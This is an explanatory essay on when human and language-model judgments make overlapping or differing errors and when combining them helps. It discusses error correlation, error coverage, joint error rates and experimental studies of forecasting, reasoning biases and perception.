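# How the errors of people and language models overlap and differ, and when combining their judgments helps

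## The co-pilot argument and what it claims

The co-pilot argument is that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text) should assist a human decision-maker rather than replace them. People and models draw on much of the same knowledge, so both can judge the same question. But they make some different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, call people and language models "co-pilots" in roughly this sense. Their participants managed the stock of a single product in an online game, with advice from a model. The participants improved on the advice by noticing that demand had shifted, or that a shipment was never going to arrive. Noticing the same things had made the model better than a standard ordering formula. Both the people and the model were therefore using judgment,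 which doesn't fit the familiar picture of a machine that calculates and a human who supplies the judgment. Baek and colleagues describe the two as "correlated enough to agree when right, independent enough to catch each other's errors".

Suppose a manager and a language model each judge whether a project will finish late. Both judgments draw on a general picture of how such projects usually go, which is shared evidence. The manager also knows that a key engineer is about to leave, while the model can draw on accounts of far more similar projects than the manager has seen or could remember. Each of these is private evidence, because only one of the two has used it.

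A model gets most of its information from its training text. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that exposure to so much text lets a model weigh cues better than any human decision-maker could, but also warns that models can reproduce distortions in the text. A model also uses the prompt, which includes any information the user supplies with the question. In the inventory game, the prompt contained a product description and calendar dates, which the model could combine with general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear. Many systems can also search the web while answering. A model can't learn from any of these sources that the engineer is leaving unless somebody writes the news down where the model can access it. Once the manager types it into the prompt, it becomes evidence that the manager and the model share.

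### The four steps

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. People and models share enough knowledge to judge the same question competently.
2. Their errors are only partly the same.
3. A combination of the two judgments can therefore beat both.
4. A real person, or a fixed rule, can obtain that gain.

The claim that the person and the model are both competent fails when either knows too little. A model with no description of the project can only repeat how projects usually go, and a manager new to the trade may not know even that. The claim looks fairly safe for public events. In a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, people took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That result is weaker evidence about one firm's project, where most of the relevant facts never reach public text.

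The claim about errors is false if the manager and the model go wrong on the same projects, perhaps because both take official schedules at face value. Even if the claim is true, combining their judgments may not help. Suppose the manager misjudges every project that the model misjudges, and a few more. Their errors then overlap only partly, but the manager is never right where the model is wrong. So the "therefore" in step 3 depends on an unstated condition. If the combination can only choose between two yes-or-no answers, the less accurate judge has to be right on some of the projects that the more accurate judge gets wrong. A judge who is less accurate overall can still meet this condition, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who is redundant.

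Even when a better combined answer exists, someone has to find it before the outcome is known. The manager may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and a fixed rule may give each judge the wrong weight. In practice, the argument is weakest at this step. Across the 106 experiments that MIT Sloan describes, combinations did worse on average than the better of the two judges alone.

### Counting the errors

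An invented set of 25 decisions in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) helps define the terms. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15. Both get the same five questions wrong, and these are called joint errors. The human is therefore right on 8 of the AI's 13 mistakes (about 62 percent), and the AI is right on 10 of the human's 15 (about 67 percent). These percentages are the error coverage, which is the share of one judge's wrong answers that the other judge gets right. Someone who always picked the right answer when either judge had it would make only 5 errors.

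Hemmer and colleagues then imagine a team that makes 9 errors. Of the 8 decisions that only the human had right, the team gets 3 right, and through discussion it also solves 3 that neither had solved alone. But it gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. The net gain over the AI is 4 decisions, out of the 13 that the AI got wrong.

Error correlation measures how strongly two judges' errors are associated across questions. At 0 there is no linear association, and at 1 the errors move together exactly. Below 0, each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. *Can You Trust What You See* (2026) tested how well people and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images they judged correctly ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any single model, and from 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models.

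The 25 invented decisions are much more favorable than that. Two judges with those error rates would share about 8 mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but the judges in the example share only 5, so the correlation between their errors is about −0.46. In contrast, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

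Judgments often come as probabilities, which can be assessed by their calibration and Brier score. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use, for example by quoting the long-run average every time. The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster tells cases apart. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25.

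### Two sources of gain

Hemmer and colleagues trace differences in error to two sources. In an information asymmetry, one judge has evidence that the other lacks, often because nobody has digitized it. In a capability asymmetry, both have the same evidence but process it differently. The departing engineer is an example of information asymmetry. The model's many similar cases involve both asymmetries, since a manager who had the same files could hardly absorb them all.

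They tested each source in an experiment. To test information, they had 101 participants estimate the prices of 15 houses, see a statistical model's estimates, and then give final figures. Some participants also had a photograph of each house, which the model did not. The model alone was off by $163,080 on average. Participants without photographs ended up off by $160,095, which could easily differ from the model's error by chance. Participants with photographs ended up off by $148,009, a clear improvement on the model, although they had been off by about $200,000 before seeing its estimates.

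In the test of capability, 144 participants classified 15 distorted pictures with help from one of two image-recognition models. Both models got 26.7 percent of these pictures wrong, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on pictures that people find hard. People got about 30 percent wrong alone, 24.7 percent wrong with the ordinary model, and 14.6 percent wrong with the specially trained one.

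Both experiments are good demonstrations that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the differences in, and neither experiment used a language model. They chose the 15 pictures so that the two models would be equally accurate on them. Over the whole test set, the specially trained model was less accurate, with an error rate of 33.8 percent against 26.7 percent for the other.

If the manager's only advantage is knowing about the engineer, one sentence in the prompt can give the model that knowledge, and the model alone may then do as well as the pair. A difference in capability is harder to remove than a difference in knowledge.

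### Why helping the person is not enough

Augmentation means that the person does better with the model than without it. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either does alone. Studies that compare assisted people only with unassisted people can show augmentation but not complementarity. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that language-model assistants improve human forecasts. This is augmentation, and by itself it doesn't show whether the model would have done better alone.

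*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reexamines seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In four of the studies, the clinicians improved but were still less accurate than the AI alone. On heart tracings, for example, their accuracy rose from 59 to 66 percent, while the AI scored 70. In the other three, clinicians who saw the AI's answer were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in each of these the unaided clinicians had been slightly more accurate than the AI. Seven studies, five of them with a simulated AI, can't settle whether that pattern is general.

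The inventory game tested whether a person and a model together did better than the better of the two alone. Baek and colleagues scored profit as a fraction of an optimistic upper limit. Participants who saw the model's advice averaged 0.534, the model alone 0.482, and participants without the model 0.466, so the pair scored about 10 percent higher than the model alone. The experiment had 69 participants and three product histories. Its "human alone" group also had the ordering formula's recommendation, so nobody worked entirely unaided. Baek and colleagues looked at when participants overrode the model and what guidance they wrote, and inferred that human and model errors are only partly correlated, but they give no correlation coefficient.

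If weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it, the group's average can beat both the model and the average unaided player, even though no individual outperforms both the model and their own unaided play. An employer might not mind, but the co-pilot argument is that the person and the model catch each other's errors, which doesn't happen here. Baek and colleagues calculated a lower bound of 30 to 60 percent, depending on the product, for the share of people who did beat both the model and their own unaided performance.

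### Getting the gain in practice

For yes-or-no questions, Campagner and colleagues give an exact condition for the last step. If the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI already agree, complementarity holds if and only if two things are true of their disagreements. When the decision sides with the person, the AI must be wrong more often than right, and when it sides with the AI, the person must be wrong more often than right. The departing engineer is what they call a "broken leg" case, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl for the uncommon occasions when a person correctly spots that an algorithm has gone wrong. A manager who overrides the model only on such occasions gets the overrides right, but complementarity still fails if the manager's own answer was right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the manager accepts the model's answer.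 A manager who overrides the model whenever its forecast is unwelcome probably gets the overrides wrong.

Byun and Wilder show that even a fully rational decision-maker may not be sure of benefiting from a model's forecasts without knowing how closely they track the truth. If the person knew this, any information in the forecast beyond what they already had would be worth using. If they don't, they can still be sure of an improvement when the model has at least some minimum skill and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with theirs. When the errors are positively correlated, an improvement can be guaranteed in fewer cases, and the model must be better or the person worse. The comparison here is with the person alone, so even augmentation is hard to guarantee, let alone complementarity.

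The answer can also change with the next model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who make imperfect use of AI advice. In this model, complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more their knowledge overlaps, the better the AI must be to help the person, and the less capable it needs to be to replace them.

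The manager also can't check for complementarity on the day of the decision, because measuring it requires outcomes. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) give this as one of several objections to treating complementarity as the gold standard. Another is that it is only relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing less badly together than either does alone. A reliable arrangement may also lack it. Always deferring to a perfect AI would be perfectly reliable, but nobody could improve on the AI's judgments. They propose treating past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside things like validation, training and monitoring after updates.

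That seems the right use for it, and it also takes account of the extra work involved, which the definition leaves out. Ferrario and colleagues subtract this work from the gain in accuracy, using a conversion rate that each institution has to set and defend. Their example is a forensic examiner who compares voices with the help of a recognition tool. The two usually agree, and each further round of checking takes scarce time and needs documentation that will withstand cross-examination, so the laboratory does better to forgo the last small improvement in accuracy.

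## Why people and language models share some mistakes and not others

A forecaster can be wrong because they lacked a fact, because they made poor use of the facts they had, or because of bad luck. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, turn this into a framework for comparing economists with language models. They write the outcome as

outcome = f(x, z) + ε

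Here x is observable information, such as published unemployment figures, and z is anything else that helps predict the outcome, such as private insight or a feel for the context. The function f gives the best forecast possible from x and z. The last term, ε, is chance, which nobody can predict.

In this framework, a person has both x and z but makes mistakes in processing them. A model has only x and must estimate what z would have added. The person is more accurate when their processing mistakes are smaller than the model's error in approximating f. In practice, a person has only some of x and some of z, since no manager has read everything in print about late projects.

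Both forecasts share the error ε. Suppose the person's own error, the model's own error and ε have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Half the variance of each judge's total error then comes from ε, so the error correlation is 0.5. If ε has four times the variance of either judge's own error, the correlation is 0.8. Two judges who think in completely different ways will therefore have positively correlated errors wherever luck plays a large part. The positive correlations that Byun and Wilder found don't by themselves show that people and models think alike.

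### Where shared mistakes come from

On some questions, the public evidence misleads anyone who relies on it. Suppose a contractor files progress reports that hide its problems. A manager and a language model both read the reports and forecast that the project will finish on time. Neither has reasoned badly. A second model given the same reports would probably make the same forecast, but someone who had visited the site might not.

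Language models learn from human writing, which contains people's mistakes along with their knowledge. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces human-like biases in models to the training text, the people who rate a model's answers in later training, and the design of the models. Many of these biases concern how information is presented. People and models can both change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its logic, and both tend to give too much weight to the first figure they see. Gaps in the written record can also cause shared mistakes. If firms write up their successes more often than their failures, a manager who reads the write-ups and a model trained on them may both expect too few delays.

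The same bias can have different causes in people and language models. Most language models process text in one direction, using only the earlier words as context for each word. According to Song and colleagues, this makes models sensitive to the order of information regardless of its content. If a manager reads the bad news first but pastes it at the end of the prompt, the order may bias the model in the opposite direction.

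A mistake that language models share with people can disappear in later models. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* describes tests of older OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on puzzles that psychologists give to people. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5 cents. The earliest models gave no sensible answer, later ones tended to answer 10 cents, and the most recent ones tested answered 5 cents.

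### A test of everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of shared mistakes. The study gave 142 people and 46 language models very short stories with a missing word or phrase and two ways to fill it. In one story, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north. Some items left out the outcome, and others left out the cause. There were 433 items in 11 categories, and each person answered 55.

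People chose the right answer 71 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Irrelevant details had a large effect on their accuracy. People did better when the thing to the north was a city than when it was a painting. In follow-up stories, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 percent correctly said colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 percent said colder.

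The models had trouble with many of the same kinds of questions as people did. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, matched the human data best. Across the 22 combinations of category and format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. On the follow-up stories, which differed only in irrelevant details, the correlation was 0.40. Both figures use people's average accuracy, so they don't measure how closely one person's errors match a model's. Averaging removes individual slips, so a single manager's errors would probably match the model's less closely. However, in 15 of the 22 combinations, the model agreed with individual participants about as well as they agreed with each other.

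Some of the answers scored as mistakes may be more reasonable than the scoring implies. A reader who reads about stew and a stove may reasonably assume that somebody is cooking, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention the stove. But this hardly matters for the co-pilot argument, because if the person and the model make the same false assumption, neither can correct the other.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. That is, they respond to the whole situation, including its particular contents, instead of reducing it to an abstract rule such as "turning around doesn't move Chicago". To test this, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the content (a painting or a mountain), and others to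 the abstract relation (north or south). Switching off the content-sensitive heads made a model's pattern of answers much less like people's. Switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random.

That is good evidence about the models, but the conclusion about people rests on their resemblance to the models, since researchers can't switch off parts of participants' brains. Different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. Inattention seems an unlikely explanation, because when a second group of people got another look at the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even defend them. Studdiford and Lupyan also accept that both people and models can represent abstract rules, but they claim that such rules explain little of how either answers these questions.

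The more accurate models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, compared with 61 percent for gemma-4-12b. The close match to human errors therefore applies mostly to weaker models, which people are unlikely to choose as co-pilots today.

### What each can bring to mind

The simplest reason people and models make different errors is that a person may have evidence the model lacks, which Hansen and colleagues call z. Examples are the engineer's departure and a manager's sense that a supplier has started to sound evasive. Another reason is that the model has more past cases to draw on.

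Having more analogies available helps only if the judge picks the right ones. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* compared how well 199 business students and eight language models did this. Each participant read two stories and then had to solve a business problem, about either supplies to a factory or a personnel program. In one story, a doctor destroys a tumor by splitting a beam of radiation into weaker beams that meet at the tumor. This was the useful analogy for the factory problem. The other story, about dolphins, was the useful analogy for the personnel problem. It illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from the cases that survived.

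The researchers measured precision, the share of the analogies used that were right for the problem, and recall, the share of the right analogies that were used. After a hint that one of the stories could help, most of the analogies the students used were right (precision of 0.70 to 0.75), but they missed most of the right ones (recall of 0.20 to 0.40). The models' recall was close to 1, but their precision was generally lower than the students'. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, came close to the students' precision and sometimes matched it.

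The models' perfect recall with the hint is weak evidence that they can recognize valid analogies, because a respondent who takes the hint as an instruction and applies whatever story is at hand will never miss one. Without the hint, most of the models had a recall near zero. Among students who got no hint, 13 of the 59 who needed the dolphin story used it, compared with none of the 48 who didn't need it. Both stories were in the prompt, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how well a model searches its own memory for comparisons.

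Even so, students missed good analogies, whereas models added bad ones. A model's list of comparisons could therefore remind a manager of something useful, if the manager can recognize the bad ones. That may be hardest with reasoning models. Some of them took the splitting of the beam to mean that no single approach suits everyone, and recommended separate training for each department. The advice is coherent and sounds sensible, but it has nothing to do with survivorship bias, the actual problem. The same models were still much better than the students at solving the problems. With the hint, they succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of trials, while 9 percent of students solved the factory problem and 37 percent solved the personnel problem.

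People and language models also have different working memory limits. Song and colleagues report that earlier information disrupts a model's retrieval of later updates far more than it does a person's. If a project file gives five successive delivery dates, a model may pick one that the supplier has since withdrawn. A manager would be more likely to remember that the date had changed, but also more likely to tire and skip much of the file. Much of the research in the survey used older models, so the size of this difference today is uncertain.

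### What models fail to see

Strong models still make mistakes about pictures that few people would make. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and when they required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five models averaged 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues point out that frontier models make such mistakes even though they have contributed to formally verified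 mathematics.

The test uses questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But it shows that some of their failures are erratic. When a model counts the mugs correctly three times and miscounts the fourth time, the mistake has little to do with how hard the question is. A person will catch most of these mistakes, though asking the model again might catch many of them too.

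The gap is much larger when the answer depends on something the picture only implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked, for example, whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and why somebody in a video stops running after a bus. People got 93.1 percent right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent at its highest reasoning effort. Even if the model had failed every question that people failed, people would have been right on about 85 percent of the questions it missed, so human error coverage was at least that high.

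Guo and colleagues kept only the 522 of 3,466 questions on which every reviewer agreed about the answer, which favors people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has a similar bias because it includes only visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models got 65.6 percent of its questions right, even when a question counted as correct if any of three tries was right.

When Guo and colleagues sorted the models' failures by cause, 53 percent came from misperceiving what was visible, 41 percent from failing to infer what wasn't, and only 5 percent from faulty logic. The models also tended to fail together. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason, so a second model would be a poor substitute for a person. The models' weakness in perception would give an advantage to a manager who can look around the building site or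 see the faces of the people who promise to finish by June, but not to one who judges the project from a spreadsheet.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

Someone can choose evidence badly and still reason from it perfectly. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) uses a game to separate these two skills. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. A player gets between 2 and 15 presses, without knowing how many, and some buttons may be unavailable on a given turn. At the end, the player has to say which button favors red.

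By Bayes' rule, each red multiplies the odds that a button is the special one, relative to any other button, by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5). Each green divides those odds by 5, so one green nearly cancels three reds. A player who counts only the reds will draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Another mistake is to gather poor evidence by continuing to press a button that has already shown several greens.

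The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won using the evidence each player had collected. If the player won less often than that, the difference was due to bad inference. The researchers then compared the ideal reasoner's win rate with that of a nearly optimal player, who also chose the presses well. The difference between these two rates was due to the original player's bad sampling.

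The 46 people who played all 100 games won about 61 percent of them on average, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best quarter of the people won about 7 percentage points more. The leading reasoning models matched or beat people at inference but were worse at sampling, where the best of them came close to the lower three quarters of the people and fell well short of the top quarter. More time to reason greatly improved a model's inference but improved its sampling only slightly.

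A model fitted to the players' behavior included a memory parameter, β. After each press, the player multiplies the previous tally by 1 − β and adds the new evidence. All evidence counts equally when β is zero, recent presses count too much when it is positive, and early presses count too much when it is negative. The best language models had values near zero, while weaker ones could be far off in either direction. Two players who see the same evidence will make different mistakes if one overweights recent presses and the other overweights early ones, even if they are equally accurate overall.

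For the manager, this suggests that a model may be better at weighing a set of facts than at deciding which fact to look for next. However, the game is very different from office work, and the models tested are no longer the strongest.

### When two causes have the same effect

People and models also differ in how they reason about competing explanations. Suppose a project finishes late, either because a supplier failed to deliver or because an engineer left. If you learn that the supplier failed to deliver, you should think it less likely that an engineer left, because the supplier's failure already explains the delay. Psychologists call this explaining away.

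An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an engineer leaves in 20 percent of projects and the supplier fails in 20 percent, independently of each other. Either problem always causes a delay, and nothing else does. If a project is late, the chance that an engineer left is about 56 percent. That chance drops back to 20 percent if you then learn that the supplier failed, but rises to 100 percent if you learn instead that the supplier delivered. The gap between the last two figures, here 80 points, is a measure of explaining away.

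Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, used this measure to compare more than 20 language models with 48 students from an earlier experiment. The questions were about causes in the economy, the weather and society. The students' gap was only about 10 points, while most models' gaps were much larger. When they knew nothing about the effect, the students also tended to change their estimate of one cause if the other was present, although the task described the causes as independent. Most models showed neither pattern, even though they had learned from human writing.

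The students' weak explaining away may not have been a mistake. The task didn't say how common the causes were or how reliably they produced the effect, so no single figure was correct. Suppose that each problem causes a delay only half the time, and that 30 percent of projects run late for other reasons. In a late project, the chance that an engineer left is then about 35 percent if the supplier delivered and 24 percent if the supplier failed, a gap of 11 points. Someone who assumes there are many unmentioned causes should explain away only a little.

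Dettki and colleagues found that people seem to allow for causes they haven't been told about. They fitted a small causal model to each set of answers, and most language models treated the stated causes as closer to the whole story than people did. A language model that reasons this way might do well on a clearly specified problem but badly on a real project, where a delay could also come from a strike, a flood or a change of mind at headquarters. A manager who allows for such causes would do better on the real project and worse on the clearly specified problem. But the prompts didn't say whether to consider other causes, which may account for some of the difference between people and models.

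Studdiford and Lupyan, by contrast, found that people and models make similar mistakes about causes, but their task was different. Dettki and colleagues stated the causal links and asked for a probability, while Studdiford and Lupyan left readers to supply the links from everyday knowledge. Whether a model shares a person's mistakes can evidently depend on how much of the problem is stated in the prompt, as well as on the model.

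### The dispute over whether models reason as people do

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models don't reason as people do, even when their answers look similar. On their account, a model has no beliefs about the world. It generates text one word at a time, following sequences that were probable in its training text, and it produces true and false sentences by the same process. They list seven differences from human judgment, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (knowing how far to trust one's own judgment) and values. For example, people learn from events they lived through and can hear anger in a voice, while a model given only a transcript may classify a threat as a neutral remark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that making models larger improves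 their fluency and coverage but doesn't remove these differences.

Studdiford and Lupyan give reasons to doubt such a sharp contrast. If a model's sensitivity to irrelevant content proves that it only matches patterns, as critics often claim, then the people who were wrong about the stew weren't reasoning either. Studdiford and Lupyan also found parts of models that respond to abstract relations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models track only patterns in language. In the button game, longer reasoning made the models' beliefs, as inferred from their choices, develop more like people's.

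This kind of evidence can't settle the matter for either side, because similar answers can come from different processes, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue, and a different process can still be a form of reasoning. Part of the disagreement is about how to define belief.

The co-pilot argument doesn't depend on whether models think like people, because the two would share only some errors either way. If models only continue text in plausible ways, they would still pick up common misconceptions from their training text, and would still be wrong along with everyone else when a contractor hides its problems. If people and models both reason by matching patterns, they would still disagree about many projects, because the manager's patterns come from a career in one industry and the model's from a vast amount of text. Even two managers with identical habits of thought would disagree if only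 one of them knew about the engineer.

The dispute matters for predicting where models will err. A manager can safely expect a model to struggle with the questions people find hard only if the model works as people do. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports that the hardest questions for people were not always the hardest for models, and the miscounted coffee mugs suggest the same. A manager would do better to check a model's record on similar questions than to rely on intuition about what should be difficult.

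### Which differences are likely to last

Differences in how people and models process information can shrink quickly. On Guo and colleagues' visual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 30.0 percent right, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 53.6 percent. The claim that ordinary people beat every model is now crossed out on the website of SimpleBench, a test made up partly of trick questions in text. The human score of 83.7 percent came from only nine people, but models are clearly catching up. Their weakness at rejecting bad analogies also looks temporary, since reasoning models had already closed much of the gap.

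As models improve, they make fewer mistakes for people to catch, but the remaining errors of people and models don't necessarily become more alike. For example, people and earlier models both said that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, but later models stopped making this mistake. Those models could then correct people on that question, but had no error there for people to correct. Models are also likely to keep their advantage in recalling a wide range of information.

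Better reasoning doesn't remove differences in access to information. In Hansen and colleagues' framework, a model that made perfect use of the information it had would still lack some information that people have. People can pass on some of this information, and Hansen and colleagues gave their models past human forecasts for this reason, though such forecasts also carry human biases. A firm could also give the model more of this information, without improving its reasoning, by connecting it to the firm's messages and personnel records.

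Some of the manager's information, z, is hard to pass on because the manager can't put it into words or doesn't realize that it matters. The manager also learns more every day. A manager who suspects trouble can call the supplier, or ask the engineer over lunch whether the rumors are true. A model can do this only if someone has given it a way to ask and the other person is willing to answer.

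## How often people and models are wrong together

How much two judges can correct each other depends on their joint error rate, the share of cases that both get wrong, which can't be worked out from the accuracy of each alone. Suppose a manager and a language model each predict whether a firm's projects will finish late. The manager is wrong about 30 percent of the projects and the model about 20 percent. The manager might be right about every project the model gets wrong, which would make the joint error rate zero, or about none of them, which would make it 20 percent.

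### From correlation to coverage

The joint error rate follows from the two error rates and the error correlation. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A judge's average score is then the error rate, e, and the variance of the scores is e(1 − e). The product of the two judges' scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so the average product is the joint error rate, J, and the covariance is J − e₁e₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, r. Solving for J gives

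J = e₁e₂ + r√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

The first term is the joint error rate when the mistakes are unrelated, and the second is what the correlation adds. For the manager and the model, the first term is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, and the square root is about 0.183.

Error coverage comes straight from J. The manager covers 1 − J/e₂ of the model's errors, and the model covers 1 − J/e₁ of the manager's. Out of 1,000 projects:

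| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only manager wrong | Only model wrong | Both right | Manager covers | Model covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 240 | 140 | 560 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 133 | 167 | 67 | 633 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.76 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 700 | 0% | 33% |

At a correlation of 0, the manager is right about 70 percent of the projects the model gets wrong, the same rate as on other projects. Even at 0.4, the manager is right about only a third of them. With these error rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.76, because the manager and the model can't both be wrong on more than the 200 projects the model gets wrong. At that maximum, the manager is wrong about all 200 and can't correct any of the model's mistakes, even though the correlation is below 1.

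The same correlation can also mean different things for different models. If a new model is wrong about only 10 percent of the projects and the correlation stays at 0.4, the joint error rate falls from 13.3 to 8.5 percent, which helps the firm. But the manager is now right about only 15 percent of the projects the model gets wrong.

Coverage can also be misleading. A coin toss gives the right answer for half of the model's errors, which is higher coverage than the manager's at a correlation of 0.4, but it also gives the wrong answer for half of the cases the model gets right. Coverage measures how many mistakes a second judge could correct if somebody knew when to listen to that judge.

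### When errors are rare

Two judges who are rarely wrong can have a low error correlation and still be wrong together much more often than they would be by chance. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals check for this before they adopt a language model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without help, the model would diagnose the same cases from the same information, and evaluators would count how often both are right, both are wrong, or only one is wrong.

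In an invented example of 1,000 cases from Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. The 15 joint errors are about twice the 7 or so expected if the two made errors independently. Yet the error correlation is only about 0.10, and each is still right on at least 80 percent of the cases the other gets wrong. Whether 15 joint errors are tolerable depends on which cases they are, and Amoei and colleagues want a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

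Measuring the overlap takes a lot of cases. Suppose a hospital accepts a model only if it can be confident that joint errors are less than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were unrelated. With the error rates in the example, a pair whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. A firm that finishes thirty projects a year has too few cases to measure the overlap that precisely. To the knowledge of Amoei and colleagues, nobody has published these counts for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

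The person and the model must also answer separately, or the audit will measure how much one influenced the other as well as how much their errors overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which a model answered either before or after the clinician. In a later analysis of 58 sampled cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. Similarly, a manager who includes a hunch in the prompt may get it back as what looks like an independent opinion.

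### Why separate judges fail together

Judges who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some questions are harder than others for nearly everyone. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while studying safety systems that run two or more versions of a program, written by different teams, so that one might work when another fails.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended an earlier model by Eckhardt and Lee to teams that use different methods. For each possible input, a program written by a given method has some probability of failing. The list of these probabilities is the method's difficulty profile. For any single input, the model assumes that the two programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the product of the two probabilities. Averaging over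 all inputs gives

joint failure rate = mean failure rate of A × mean failure rate of B + covariance of the two difficulty profiles

Suppose A is the manager and B is the model, and half of the projects are easy to predict and half are hard. The manager is wrong about 10 percent of the easy projects and 50 percent of the hard ones, an average of 30 percent. The model is wrong about 5 percent and 35 percent, an average of 20 percent. Both are wrong about 0.5 percent of the easy projects and 17.5 percent of the hard ones, or 9 percent overall. The product of their average error rates is 6 percent, and the covariance is the remaining 3 percentage points. The manager's coverage of the model's errors falls from 70 to 55 percent, even though neither judge has influenced the other.

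Once someone knows that a project is hard, learning that the manager was wrong about it doesn't change the probability that the model was wrong too. But someone who knows only that the manager was wrong should raise the probability that the project was hard from 50 to 83 percent, and the probability that the model was also wrong from 20 to 30 percent.

The covariance can also be negative. If the model were wrong about 35 percent of the projects that the manager finds easy and 5 percent of those the manager finds hard, both would be wrong about only 3 percent of all projects, and the manager would be right about 85 percent of the projects the model gets wrong. Littlewood and Miller show that a pair can, in theory, do better than it would if its errors were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that this happened in one rather contrived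 experiment, but they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

Difficulty matters most when failures cluster in a few unusual cases. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a program handles 99 percent of inputs without trouble and may fail on the remaining 1 percent. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on about 0.003 percent of inputs. In the example, they fail together on 0.37 percent, about 110 times as often.

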